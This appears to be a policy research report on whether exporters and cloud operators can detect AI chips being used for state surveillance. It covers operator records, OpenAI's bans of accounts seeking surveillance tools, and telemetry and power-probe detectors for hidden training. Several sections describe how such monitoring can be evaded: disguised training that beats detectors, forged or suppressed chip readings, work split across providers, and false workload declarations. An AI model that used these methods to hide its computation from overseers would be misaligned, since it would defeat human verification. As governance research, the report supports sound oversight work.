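All four tasks together need about 2,400 chips, or 7% of one company's allowance. The share would fall below 1% if every estimate were ten times too high, and rise to about two-thirds, nearly all of it for video, if every estimate were ten times too low. The totals mix different chips, and the A100 figures for speech probably overstate the number of GB300s needed, but NVIDIA advises leaving 10% to 15% of video capacity spare. Errors can also compound. Ten times as many cameras, each needing ten times as much computing, would take 200,000 chips.

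A state could therefore transcribe its citizens' calls on a few racks of a site used almost entirely for ordinary work, and the site's total size would be very little evidence of this. Continuous video analysis across a whole country would take 20,000 chips, which would be hard to disguise as a small customer's workload.

### Why training thresholds miss surveillance

Governments designed the best-known reporting thresholds to find companies that train the most powerful models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered computing clusters in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic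 risks.

The speech system falls far below all of these. An A100 peaks at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 250 of them reach about 8 × 10¹⁶, less than a thousandth of the American threshold for clusters. Even at constant peak speed, they would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The half-day job of adapting a model takes less than a two-millionth of that number.

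The training thresholds also don't count inference. The 2,000 chips analysing a city's video could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight months at peak speed, and the state would have nothing to report because it hadn't trained a model. The cluster threshold applies to a whole installation, whatever its chips are doing. By Nvidia's published peak speeds, 35,000 GB300s in one building would come close to it. A report would show that a very large cluster exists, which the exporter already knows from having licensed the chips.

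Lowering the threshold enough to catch the speech system would cover any customer renting half a rack of GB300s, including hospitals, universities and call centres that transcribe their own calls. About 31 GB300s have the same peak speed as 250 A100s, and Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72. Officials would receive many reports and could not use chip counts to tell a call centre from an intelligence agency. Small systems are also easier to run outside an inspected site. To be useful against surveillance, reports would have to name the customer and describe the work, and the operator is most likely to have that information.

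## What can a cloud operator see of its customers' work?

An operator can usually identify a customer and count the chips it rents, but has much more trouble telling what the customer uses them for. Cloud companies offer privacy as part of their service, and some have built their systems so that their own staff can't see what customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and drew on interviews with several of them. It found that operators already collect details of accounts, bills and machine performance, but not customers' code or data.

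### The layers of an operator's records

The table shows which of the four questions (where, who, what kind of computation and for what purpose) each layer of records helps to answer. Practice varies between operators, especially for job scheduling and file names.

| Layer | What operators record by default | What they could also record | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing | Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses, times of access | Ultimate owners, a declared purpose | Who |
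| Hardware rented | Type and number of chips, hours, building | Whether the rental fits the declared purpose | Where; what kind, roughly |
| Job scheduling | Start and end times, if the tenant uses the operator's scheduler | Job names, names of software packages | What kind |
| Network traffic | Volume in and out | Sources, destinations and timing over long periods | Who; what kind; sometimes purpose |
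| Stored data | Volume, location, growth | File names and types; contents, if the operator has the keys | What kind; sometimes purpose |
| Prompts and outputs | Often up to 30 days of text, if the operator serves the model | Patterns across many requests and accounts | What kind; purpose |

Account details are the easiest information for customers to fake. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of what they tell an operator about themselves, but can hardly alter the record of which machines they rented and for how long, because the operator creates that record. An operator may even be able to link a front company to a ministry if the company's staff log in from the ministry's network.

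The hardware record sets an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have used, which is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and the hours rented. For example, a customer with eight chips can't be analysing the video from 100,000 cameras.

If a tenant submits jobs through the cloud operator's scheduler, the operator's records show when each job started and how many machines it used. If the tenant rents machines by the month and runs its own scheduler, the records show only that the machines are occupied. Job names are weak evidence in either case because the tenant chooses them. Operators also collect telemetry, such as power draw, which can help identify the kind of computation.

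Network traffic may be more useful. Operators meter the data that enters and leaves a data centre and sometimes bill for it. The Israeli military's archive on Azure reportedly took up about 58 megabytes per hour of audio. At that rate, a state sending a million three-minute calls an hour to a data centre would transmit 2.9 terabytes an hour, or a steady 6.4 gigabits a second. The transcripts would be roughly a thousandth of that size, so nearly all the traffic would flow inwards. Ordinary phone compression could cut the inflow to about a tenth.

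Video creates more network traffic for the operator to see. If 100,000 cameras each sent 2 megabits a second, the operator would have to provide 200 gigabits a second of capacity. If small processors near the cameras encoded the faces first and sent only the encodings, 100,000 faces a second would need only 0.8 gigabits a second.

The source of the traffic probably matters more than the volume. If a customer that calls itself a logistics firm received a round-the-clock stream of data from a national phone company's exchanges, the operator would have good reason to ask why. The stream wouldn't prove surveillance, because phone companies also need to store recordings of their customer-service calls.

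Operators know how much data each tenant stores, where it is and how fast it is growing. Such records helped Microsoft confirm part of the Unit 8200 story. But according to Heim and colleagues, operators don't look at the data itself without the customer's permission, except to keep their systems running or when the law compels them.

An operator can learn the most about a customer's purpose when it also runs the model, because the customer then sends it prompts. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. But it keeps no such logs for audio transcription, the service a state would need to process phone calls. Microsoft says that in its version of OpenAI's service, automated checks flag suspicious content, which authorised employees may then read. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a similar arrangement at Amazon's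 cloud business, which automates detection and stores or reviews content only in limited cases.

Customers with sensitive data can often opt out of some monitoring. Microsoft's staff do not review prompts from customers that it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring", and Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. OpenAI requires customers who choose to keep their data in the United Arab Emirates to get special approval and use a setting that generally keeps their content out of the abuse logs. It has the same logging rule for most other regions outside the United States. As a result, OpenAI keeps less evidence about customers using the Emirati region than about an ordinary customer in America.

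### What hides the work from the operator

A customer can encrypt its stored files and keep the keys, so the operator cannot read them. But a machine has to decrypt a recording to transcribe it. During transcription, the readable audio is in the memory of a computer that the operator owns, and the design of that computer determines whether the operator can access it.

AWS says that on its main rented servers, nobody can log in to the underlying machine, read a tenant's memory or open encrypted storage. Even its most privileged staff can use only a limited set of maintenance commands, which the system logs. AWS says the security firm NCC Group has examined these claims. The restrictions apply to ordinary rentals by default. However, AWS designed the system and could presumably redesign it, so customers still have to trust the company.

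Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. The processor encrypts a tenant's memory with a key that the operator can't read. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The tenant checks the signature before releasing the key to its data. If the operator had added a program to copy the data, the attestation would not match the software the tenant expected, and the tenant could withhold the key. Heim and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 chips and recent server processors from Intel and AMD support this. The operator can still count the chips and measure the traffic, but it can't read what the software is processing.

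Some tenants rent bare machines and install their own operating systems. The operator then loses readings, such as how busy each chip is, that it would normally get from its own software running beneath the tenant's. It can still measure the electricity supplied to the machines and the traffic through the network switches.

A sealed government cloud removes those measurements as well, because the agency runs the machines and the supplier isn't the operator at all.

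### The view from each of the four arrangements

In a cloud region run by a company foreign to the host state, such as Microsoft's Azure in G42's buildings, that single company has all the records except the protected content. An outsider is unlikely to get a better view, yet this level of access was not enough for Microsoft to notice Unit 8200's archive.

On the jointly run campus in Abu Dhabi, the records are likely to be spread across several companies. G42, which runs the facilities, would know how much power each hall draws and who enters it. An American cloud company there would know its own tenants' accounts and traffic. If one of those tenants is a reseller, the cloud company's records would identify the reseller but not its customers. A ministry could also divide its work between two cloud companies so that neither sees all of it. Heim and colleagues recommend standardised reporting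 across providers to prevent such splitting, although they were mainly concerned with companies hiding the training of very large models.

Outsiders will learn only what Humain chooses to tell them about its site in Saudi Arabia or what its export licence requires it to report. Because Humain is state-owned, a report that it had found no misuse by the Saudi police would be weak evidence unless somebody else could check the records.

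The supplier of a sealed system inside a ministry might infer from frequent orders for replacement parts that the machines are busy, but not what they are doing.

### What OpenAI found when it could read the prompts

OpenAI's threat reports on banned ChatGPT accounts show how much an operator can learn from content. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a group of users who probably worked in China. They wrote in Chinese and kept mainland office hours. They used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool meant to scan social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and pass the results to the authorities. One user also asked for help debugging code that appeared to belong to the tool.

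OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described two more such users. One wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would search for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The other, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs were travelling.

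OpenAI banned further accounts in 2026 after their users asked for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send alerts. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The newest of the reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), is about influence operations.

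These cases are better evidence of purpose than a billing record, because the users stated their purpose in writing. No chip measurement would reveal that somebody wanted to track Uyghur travellers. However, OpenAI did not observe any of these users running the surveillance itself on ChatGPT. They used it for proposals, code and promotional material, and OpenAI could not confirm whether a Chinese government body had ever used the probe or the travel system.

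The actual monitoring probably happens elsewhere. The code from the February 2025 case referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and that is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. OpenAI could not tell whether or where anyone had used the code.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. According to those reports, teams in one province had experimented with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. All three are open-weight models, so the teams could run them on their own machines. ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

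OpenAI learned about those models only because someone pasted a report into ChatGPT. A tenant running the same models on rented chips would send no prompts to OpenAI, and the operator of the chips would have none of the data in the last row of the table. The bans may also have caught mostly careless people, since an agency with strict security rules would be unlikely to type its plans into a foreign chatbot. OpenAI calls its October 2025 findings a limited snapshot of individual users.

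### Contracts and secrecy laws

An operator that finds misuse needs the right to act on it. OpenAI could ban users for misuse because its policies prohibit communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of governments that seek to suppress personal freedoms. Such explicit wording is important because terms that forbid only illegal use would not cover an interior ministry whose country's law permits the surveillance.

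Heim and colleagues rate suspending a customer as highly feasible, since operators control the machines and already suspend customers regularly. Operators cannot currently switch off one harmful model and leave the account open unless they can see the customer's code or data.

Rights to audit the customer appear less common. Usually the customer, such as a bank or ministry, audits the cloud operator's security. To check how a ministry uses its chips, an operator would need a contract that let it demand a description of the work, question the people in charge and examine samples of the input data. An exporter could make such a clause a condition of a licence.

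Under Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's 2021 cloud contract, Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported this in an investigation republished by The Wire, using leaked finance ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract. The protected customers include security services and military units, according to excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials wanted these terms because they expected legal challenges over the use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza.

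The contract also reportedly requires Google or Amazon to send Israel a secret signal if a foreign court orders the company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The signal is a payment whose amount identifies the court's country. If the company can't legally reveal even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Guardian presented a legal opinion that the scheme circumvents American and European law. Google and Amazon have denied evading any legal obligations.

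Google has described Nimbus differently in public. In a statement to The Intercept, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced, Google spokesperson Anna Kowalczyk said that the contract wasn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence. She also said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. That may be compatible with the leaked contract, since a ministry can agree to rules that Google has no right to enforce. But a company that can't act on misuse has little reason to look for it.

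A host state's laws can prevent an operator from telling the exporter what it knows. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A security agency in another country could have a similar effect by classifying its cloud contract, since the operator's local employees would then risk prosecution for discussing it.

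By contrast, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities, with the proper legal orders, to demand data that American cloud companies control abroad. Such a company could receive contradictory orders from two governments. It can't decrypt files if only the customer has the key. The Act would probably be of little help in obtaining records that a Saudi state company keeps in Saudi Arabia.

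### Should operators monitor their tenants?

Supporters of monitoring can point out that an operator is often the only outsider with continuous records of what the chips are doing. Banks already have to verify their customers and can ask them to explain suspicious transactions. Cloud companies don't offer complete confidentiality either. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected cases for human review, even when it has agreed not to retain the customer's content.

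Surveillance is harder to recognise than an illegal image. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it encounters falls into a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on context. To catch abuse without disrupting ordinary users, its investigators look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests. Finding these patterns requires the operator to keep more data for longer.

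The privacy objection is especially strong in the countries at issue. A data centre's tenants may include hospitals, newspapers and lawyers for political prisoners. If an operator can read the interior ministry's files, it can probably read these tenants' files too, and the police could order it to do so. A system built to detect repression could then be used to carry it out. AWS says its design protects customers' data even from "coerced disclosure". This benefits dissidents, but it protects a secret police force equally well.

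Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could also make it harder for American companies to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. A government that dislikes one company's questions can buy from another that asks fewer.

Companies that serve models are trying different compromises. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's earlier checks for customers with zero retention examined each interaction separately, as its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow warning without the prompts. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed the new system as an option.

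Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali also acknowledges unsolved problems, including how customers could appeal and how to handle software updates. These systems work where the operator runs the model. If a ministry rents chips and runs its own software, the operator would need the ministry's consent to install anything similar.

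For rented chips, using the records that operators already have would be more practical. An operator could require police forces, intelligence agencies and interior ministries to declare their workloads in advance. It could then compare each declaration with the number of chips the customer uses, the growth in its storage and the sources of its traffic, and suspend customers who could not explain a mismatch. The operator would not have to open anybody's files, and the checks would not apply to hospitals or newspapers. A ministry could still declare a false purpose that fits its traffic, or rent the chips through a company with no apparent link to it.

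## Can measurements of a chip show what kind of work it is doing?

Measurements of a chip can show the broad category of work it is doing. Power, memory use and data traffic follow different patterns when a chip trains a model, runs a finished one (inference) or does other computing, such as a physics simulation. In 2026 researchers ran three experiments to test how reliably they could tell these apart. They had in mind agreements to limit the training of powerful models, so they looked for hidden training and treated inference as acceptable. Surveillance consists mainly of inference, which limits how useful their detectors would be against it.

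### Why training and inference leave different traces

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, so the current in its supply cables rises and falls with its workload. During training, the chip repeats three steps for each batch of examples. In the forward pass, it runs the batch through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors in those predictions to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers should change. It then updates those numbers.

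The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For the same amount of text, training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference, which needs only the forward pass. The weight update takes little arithmetic but moves a lot of data to and from memory, so much of the chip is idle and its power draw briefly dips.

Inference with a language model has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and resembles the forward pass of training. It then generates the answer one token at a time. It must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate the answer.

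Average readings from a chip can't reliably distinguish training from inference, because the two can produce similar values. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) examined 286 configurations of work other than training, mostly inference, on one type of chip. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. A detector therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

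Memory use can also help show whether a chip is training a model or running one. Training usually takes more memory than running the same model, because the chip has to store the planned changes to the model's numbers as well as the numbers themselves.

When many chips train one model together, each typically processes different examples, and they have to combine their results before updating the model. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so they all compute at the same time and then exchange data at the same time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with high power during the computing and lower power during the exchange. Chips that answer users' requests have no such steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

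### Nine readings from the chip itself

In their experiment, published in June, Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves. They recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data went into and out of the chip. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and they don't include the model or its data.

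The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200 for data centres, totalling about 117 chip-hours. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. The inference jobs included chatbots, image generation and speech recognition with Whisper. The other jobs were scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, graphics rendering and video processing. The researchers then built a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, to label 30-second stretches of readings as training or not.

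The labels were correct 98.2% of the time. The detector caught 98.9% of the training stretches (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary jobs run on a chip model that the researchers had left out of its examples.

Even a low false-positive rate can make most of the detector's flags wrong if little of the work at a site is training. Suppose 1% of the work is training and the detector checks 10,000 stretches of readings. It would catch 99 of the 100 that are training, but it would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A verifier could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more training.

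For surveillance, the more basic difficulty is that the labels are too broad to identify it. Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, is correctly labeled as inference, and so is a chatbot. Rahman and Tajdari counted video processing with FFmpeg, a common video conversion program, as work unrelated to AI. They don't report testing camera analysis, which combines video processing with inference.

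### A probe on the power cable

In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reported an experiment that didn't rely on the chip's own readings. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe senses the magnetic field that the current creates, and they sampled its output about 10 million times a second.

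The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. These covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 open-weight language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 kinds of activity unrelated to AI, including idling. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

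The update was the most recognisable part of training. Nearly all of the signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, so a verifier could use slower equipment. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples a second.

The inference recordings covered only models reading prompts, not writing answers. Kimpson, a co-author of the data-centre simulation, later tested how well the method transfers by rebuilding the detector from the published recordings and applying it to a different language model. The rebuilt detector never mistook answer-writing for training. But one version, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, labelled every stretch of prompt-reading as training. A version without those examples made that mistake only 2.4% of the time. The rebuilding may explain part of the failure, because the rebuilt detector was 91% accurate on the original recordings, compared with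 97% for the original detector. Still, a detector that is accurate in one laboratory can fail completely on a permitted job in another.

### Comparing the current with declared work

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took a different approach, training a detector only on permitted work. First, the user declares its workloads, and the verifier records the chip's supply current while each one runs. Later, the verifier monitors the current and raises an alarm when it stops resembling the recordings.

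Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, although it had not learned from any examples of training. That figure comes from recordings from the days used to develop the method, which tends to overstate a detector's performance.

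A test on a separate day provides stronger evidence. Kimpson hid short episodes of training within declared inference, and the detector caught all 188 that counted towards the result, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

But the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. It spent less than half an hour writing answers, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate of false alarms during such work could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large site, since inspectors would get about 4,000 alarms an hour from 35,000 chips.

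An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip did heavy computing unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time, correctly, because nobody had declared that work. This makes the method more relevant to surveillance than a detector for training. If a ministry declared weather simulations and ran speech recognition, the detector would probably raise an alarm based on the current. It is less clear whether it would do so if the ministry declared one speech model and ran another, because Kimpson used only one language model.

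### Detection of disguised training

A user who knows about the monitoring could try to make training look like permitted work. All three experiments included disguised training. The table gives detection rates for disguises that the detector had not learned from.

| Experiment | Disguised training detected | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 92% on average, across 20 types of disguise | 43% |
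| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three of four types | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of windows, for five types | 99.9% |

Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught every disguise once it had learned from examples of that disguise. It did worst against new disguises by attackers who could study an earlier version of the detector, catching between 43% and 87% of the disguised training. An exporter that relied on such a detector would therefore have to keep secret how it works. Kimpson's figures look best, but that test left out the type of disguise that worked best in the other two experiments, and none of its disguises were adapted to the detector.

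These results concern attempts to hide training. If the verifier permitted inference, a ministry could transcribe phone calls without disguising the work.

### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has falsified the chip's readings. As a check, they compared the power reported by a desktop computer's chip with readings from a plug at the wall, and for ordinary jobs the two rose and fell almost one for one. But the computer was their own, and they had no reason to falsify its readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever has full control of a machine can reset, forge or suppress these readings. Even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its own use.

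The value of telemetry depends on who runs the machines. In the cloud region Microsoft runs in G42's buildings, a ministry that rents chips in the ordinary way controls its own software but not the system underneath, so Microsoft could probably trust the readings. Humain, which is to run its own machines, could send an outside verifier last week's readings from permitted work in place of current ones. Telemetry from such an operator would need tamper-resistant reporting, which today's chips lack.

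Privacy protections can also remove the readings a verifier needs. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Nvidia recommended turning telemetry off for confidential computing after researchers showed that one user could spy on another's model through power and temperature readings. A tenant that follows this advice has a legitimate reason for turning telemetry off.

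Monfared and colleagues propose tests that don't depend on the chip's own readings. In one, the verifier sends the chip a puzzle that takes a known amount of work, then times the answer. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. Other tests measure how fast the chip can multiply matrices, or check whether data is in its own memory. These tests can indicate how heavily somebody is using a chip, but they are little help in determining whether it is transcribing speech or simulating the weather.

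A verifier's own probe avoids the problem of forged readings, but somebody has to install it inside the data centre and protect it. That requires the host state's consent and, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, probably a continuous presence on site.

Kimpson's method also depends on good recordings of permitted work, and these are harder to get than they sound:

- The recordings have to be complete. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out, the detector flagged all of it. When idle time was missing, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. These failures are at least obvious.
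- They have to cover several days. A detector that learned from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.
- They have to be clean. If the operator runs training while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to accept it. It then misses hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong.

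The verifier can catch some silent failures by running known training on the chip and checking whether the detector flags it. This check would have exposed the fault in one set-up, where the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes and flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would have missed another faulty detector, which flagged more than 99% of openly run training but none of the training in the hidden run that most resembled declared work.

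### From one chip to a data centre

The experiments were much smaller than the sites in question. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, all in one machine, and did not test a service that handles many users' requests at the same time. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of ordinary work total about 78 minutes on one chip. Kimpson's language model had 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model Gargiulo and Kulp tested. None of the experiments used one probe to measure several chips at once, so it is unclear whether a verifier would need 35,000 probes for 35,000 chips or could manage with far fewer.

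One meter on the whole building's power supply would be much easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea, but only on simulated data. Their detector follows the once-a-second rhythm of training, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down, and needs at least two meter readings a second. From five minutes of readings, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings of permitted work. When training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect, it caught as few as 27% of runs in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day.

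This method would find a large training run, but surveillance doesn't require one. In the simulation, the run accounted for 90% of the site's computing load at its peak, and the researchers treated several smaller training jobs as normal background. Eight chips adapting a speech model to a local dialect for half a day would go undetected among thousands of others. The detector can also misclassify any load that rises and falls in a similar pattern as training.

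How much power a chip draws is weaker evidence of the kind of work it is doing than how that power varies over time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total power only loosely limits how much undeclared computing a chip could have done, because the energy per operation varies widely.

Despite these limits, measurements could help check a host state's general claims, such as the Saudi description of Humain's chips as an asset for training national models. Trustworthy readings over several months could show whether the chips mostly trained models or mostly ran them. A lot of inference would not prove bad faith, since models are trained to be used, but it would give the exporter a reason to ask which models were running and for whom.

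### Finer labels

A verifier looking for surveillance would want to know more than that a chip is doing inference. Some studies have tried to identify the model, or at least its type. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes a study that identified a language model's family and settings from a chip's power and temperature readings. Another study identified which language model was running from data-transfer readings. These studies came from security research, where the person taking the measurements is an attacker. They suggest that ordinary telemetry contains more information than the training detectors use and is less private than its advocates hope.

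*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed counters, which record what happens during individual steps of a calculation. Rahman and Tajdari report that the study separated families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy. However, the code published with the study, in sept-usc's *Wave* repository on GitHub, only checks whether a language model is larger or smaller than its operator claims. It can do this because the amount of arithmetic depends on how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The tests use claims 25% above or below the true size, on two consumer chips and an H100.

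A size check could expose some false declarations, such as a ministry's claim to be running a very large chatbot when the counters are consistent only with a small model. But many models have similar sizes, and sept-usc's tests cover only language models. Collecting the counters also adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, according to Rahman and Tajdari, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That might be acceptable for an occasional spot check, but not for continuous monitoring.

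For camera surveillance, the most useful extra reading may be the load on the video decoder. Nvidia's data-centre chips have separate circuits for turning compressed video into frames, and the chips can report how busy these circuits are. A text chatbot or a system that transcribes phone calls does not need them. If the decoder and the rest of the chip were both busy for weeks, the chip would probably be analysing video. A load that stayed the same day and night would suggest that the video came from fixed cameras, because people upload fewer clips at night.

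None of the three experiments tested this. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings leave out the decoder, and a current probe measures the chip's total current without separating the decoder's share. A busy decoder would suggest that the chip is processing video, but an idle one would not rule out camera analysis, since ordinary processors can also decode video. A busy decoder would also be normal for a traffic authority, a factory that inspects its products by camera or a company that trains models on video. As with all telemetry, the reading would be reliable only if whoever controls the machine reported it honestly.

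Rahman and Tajdari distinguished chips that were training a model from chips doing other work. Gargiulo and Kulp did the same, and also separated inference from work unrelated to AI. Kimpson tested whether a chip's electrical current matched recordings of declared work. These studies all concern the kind of computation a chip is doing, and inferring the purpose of that computation is a separate problem.

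## Can a surveillance model be told apart from a lawful one?

Inspectors usually can't tell a surveillance model from a lawful one by examining the model or the computation, because a state can run the same software on the same chips for a public service and for repression. The two uses differ in whose data goes in, who is on the watchlist, who receives the results and what the law allows. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats the chips' end use as a separate question from their location and their users.

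### Three matched pairs

These pairs are illustrations, not documented cases.

Face-recognition software at an airport gate compares a traveller's face with those of the passengers booked on the flight. The same software can compare faces filmed at a protest march with a list of known activists. The model's weights and the computation for each face are identical in both cases. Nobody can tell from an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a face, whether the person is a tourist, a hijacker or a union organiser. The passenger list may be shorter, but border police also compare travellers with long watch lists, so the size of the list isn't enough to tell the two uses apart.

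Transcribing an hour of speech with Whisper takes about the same amount of computing whether a hospital is transcribing calls to its advice line or a security service is transcribing tapped calls.

A city might use a language model to sort residents' messages into "roads", "water" or "housing", while an interior ministry uses the same model to sort social media posts into "loyal", "critical" or "organiser". In both jobs, the model reads a short text and writes one word, and the instructions differ by a few dozen words. In most language models, the amount of arithmetic depends on the number of tokens, not their meaning.

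*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a partial exception. Some models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. An operator could log which sub-networks were active, and over time the log might show whether a service mostly writes code, recalls facts or reasons at length. None of the vendors that Ansari examined offers such logs to customers. The categories are also too broad to distinguish the city from the ministry, since both are classifying short texts, perhaps in the same language.

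The purpose can even change after the computation has finished. The city might sort complaints for a year and then give the ministry the ones about police violence. No measurement taken during the sorting could have revealed this, because the lawful and repressive uses rely on the same computation.

The host state's law doesn't reliably distinguish the members of each pair either, because a parliament can legalise both. An exporter would need its own standard, such as international human-rights law, and would have to apply it to facts outside the data centre.

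### Evidence that could separate the pairs

Other evidence can make one explanation more likely than the other, but each kind can also make a lawful job look suspicious or be absent when surveillance is going on.

| Evidence | What might raise suspicion | Innocent explanation | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A speech model for a minority's language | A hospital that treats that minority | Use a general model that covers many languages |
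| Constant inflow | Data from street cameras or phone exchanges, day and night | Traffic control, or a national emergency line | Send recordings in batches, or send only embeddings |
| Database contents | A list of journalists and activists | Press accreditation, or police protection for people under threat | Label opponents as fraud suspects, or keep the list elsewhere |
| Connections to police systems | Matches that go straight to officers | Airport security, or a search for stolen cars | Let officers log in through an ordinary web account |
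| Staff testimony | An account of whom the system targets | A technician who misunderstood a lawful investigation | Divide the work so that few people know its purpose |

Knowing which model is running is most useful when that model has few lawful uses. For example, a network that sorts faces by ethnicity would be hard to justify at an airport gate. But knowing that someone is running Whisper, a speech recognition model, reveals almost nothing about their purpose. A ministry can also use a general vision-language model instead of a specialised one.

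An inspector can learn more about a system's purpose from the contents of its databases than from any measurement of traffic or power. An archive of a whole population's calls is difficult to explain as customer service. A watch list is more ambiguous, because repressive governments often charge their opponents with ordinary crimes. An inspector might find "tax evasion" next to a name and have no way of knowing that the person was listed for organising a strike.

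Staff can describe intentions, which none of the other evidence records directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters. This matters here because phone surveillance can run on few chips. But a former employee may have a grudge or be repeating rumours, and a state can coach the witnesses it offers. A lack of whistleblowers is also hardly evidence of innocence in a country that jails them.

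Counting the signs can mislead, because lawful security work produces several of them together. An airport has face recognition, constant camera feeds, a watch list and a direct line to the police, so a checklist that counted these would rate it as more suspicious than a ministry that uploads its recordings once a night.

### A hypothetical surveillance detector

Nobody appears to have built a detector for surveillance. Suppose one existed and was as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's detector for training, with 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate. Suppose also that it checked 10,000 jobs, of which 50 were surveillance.

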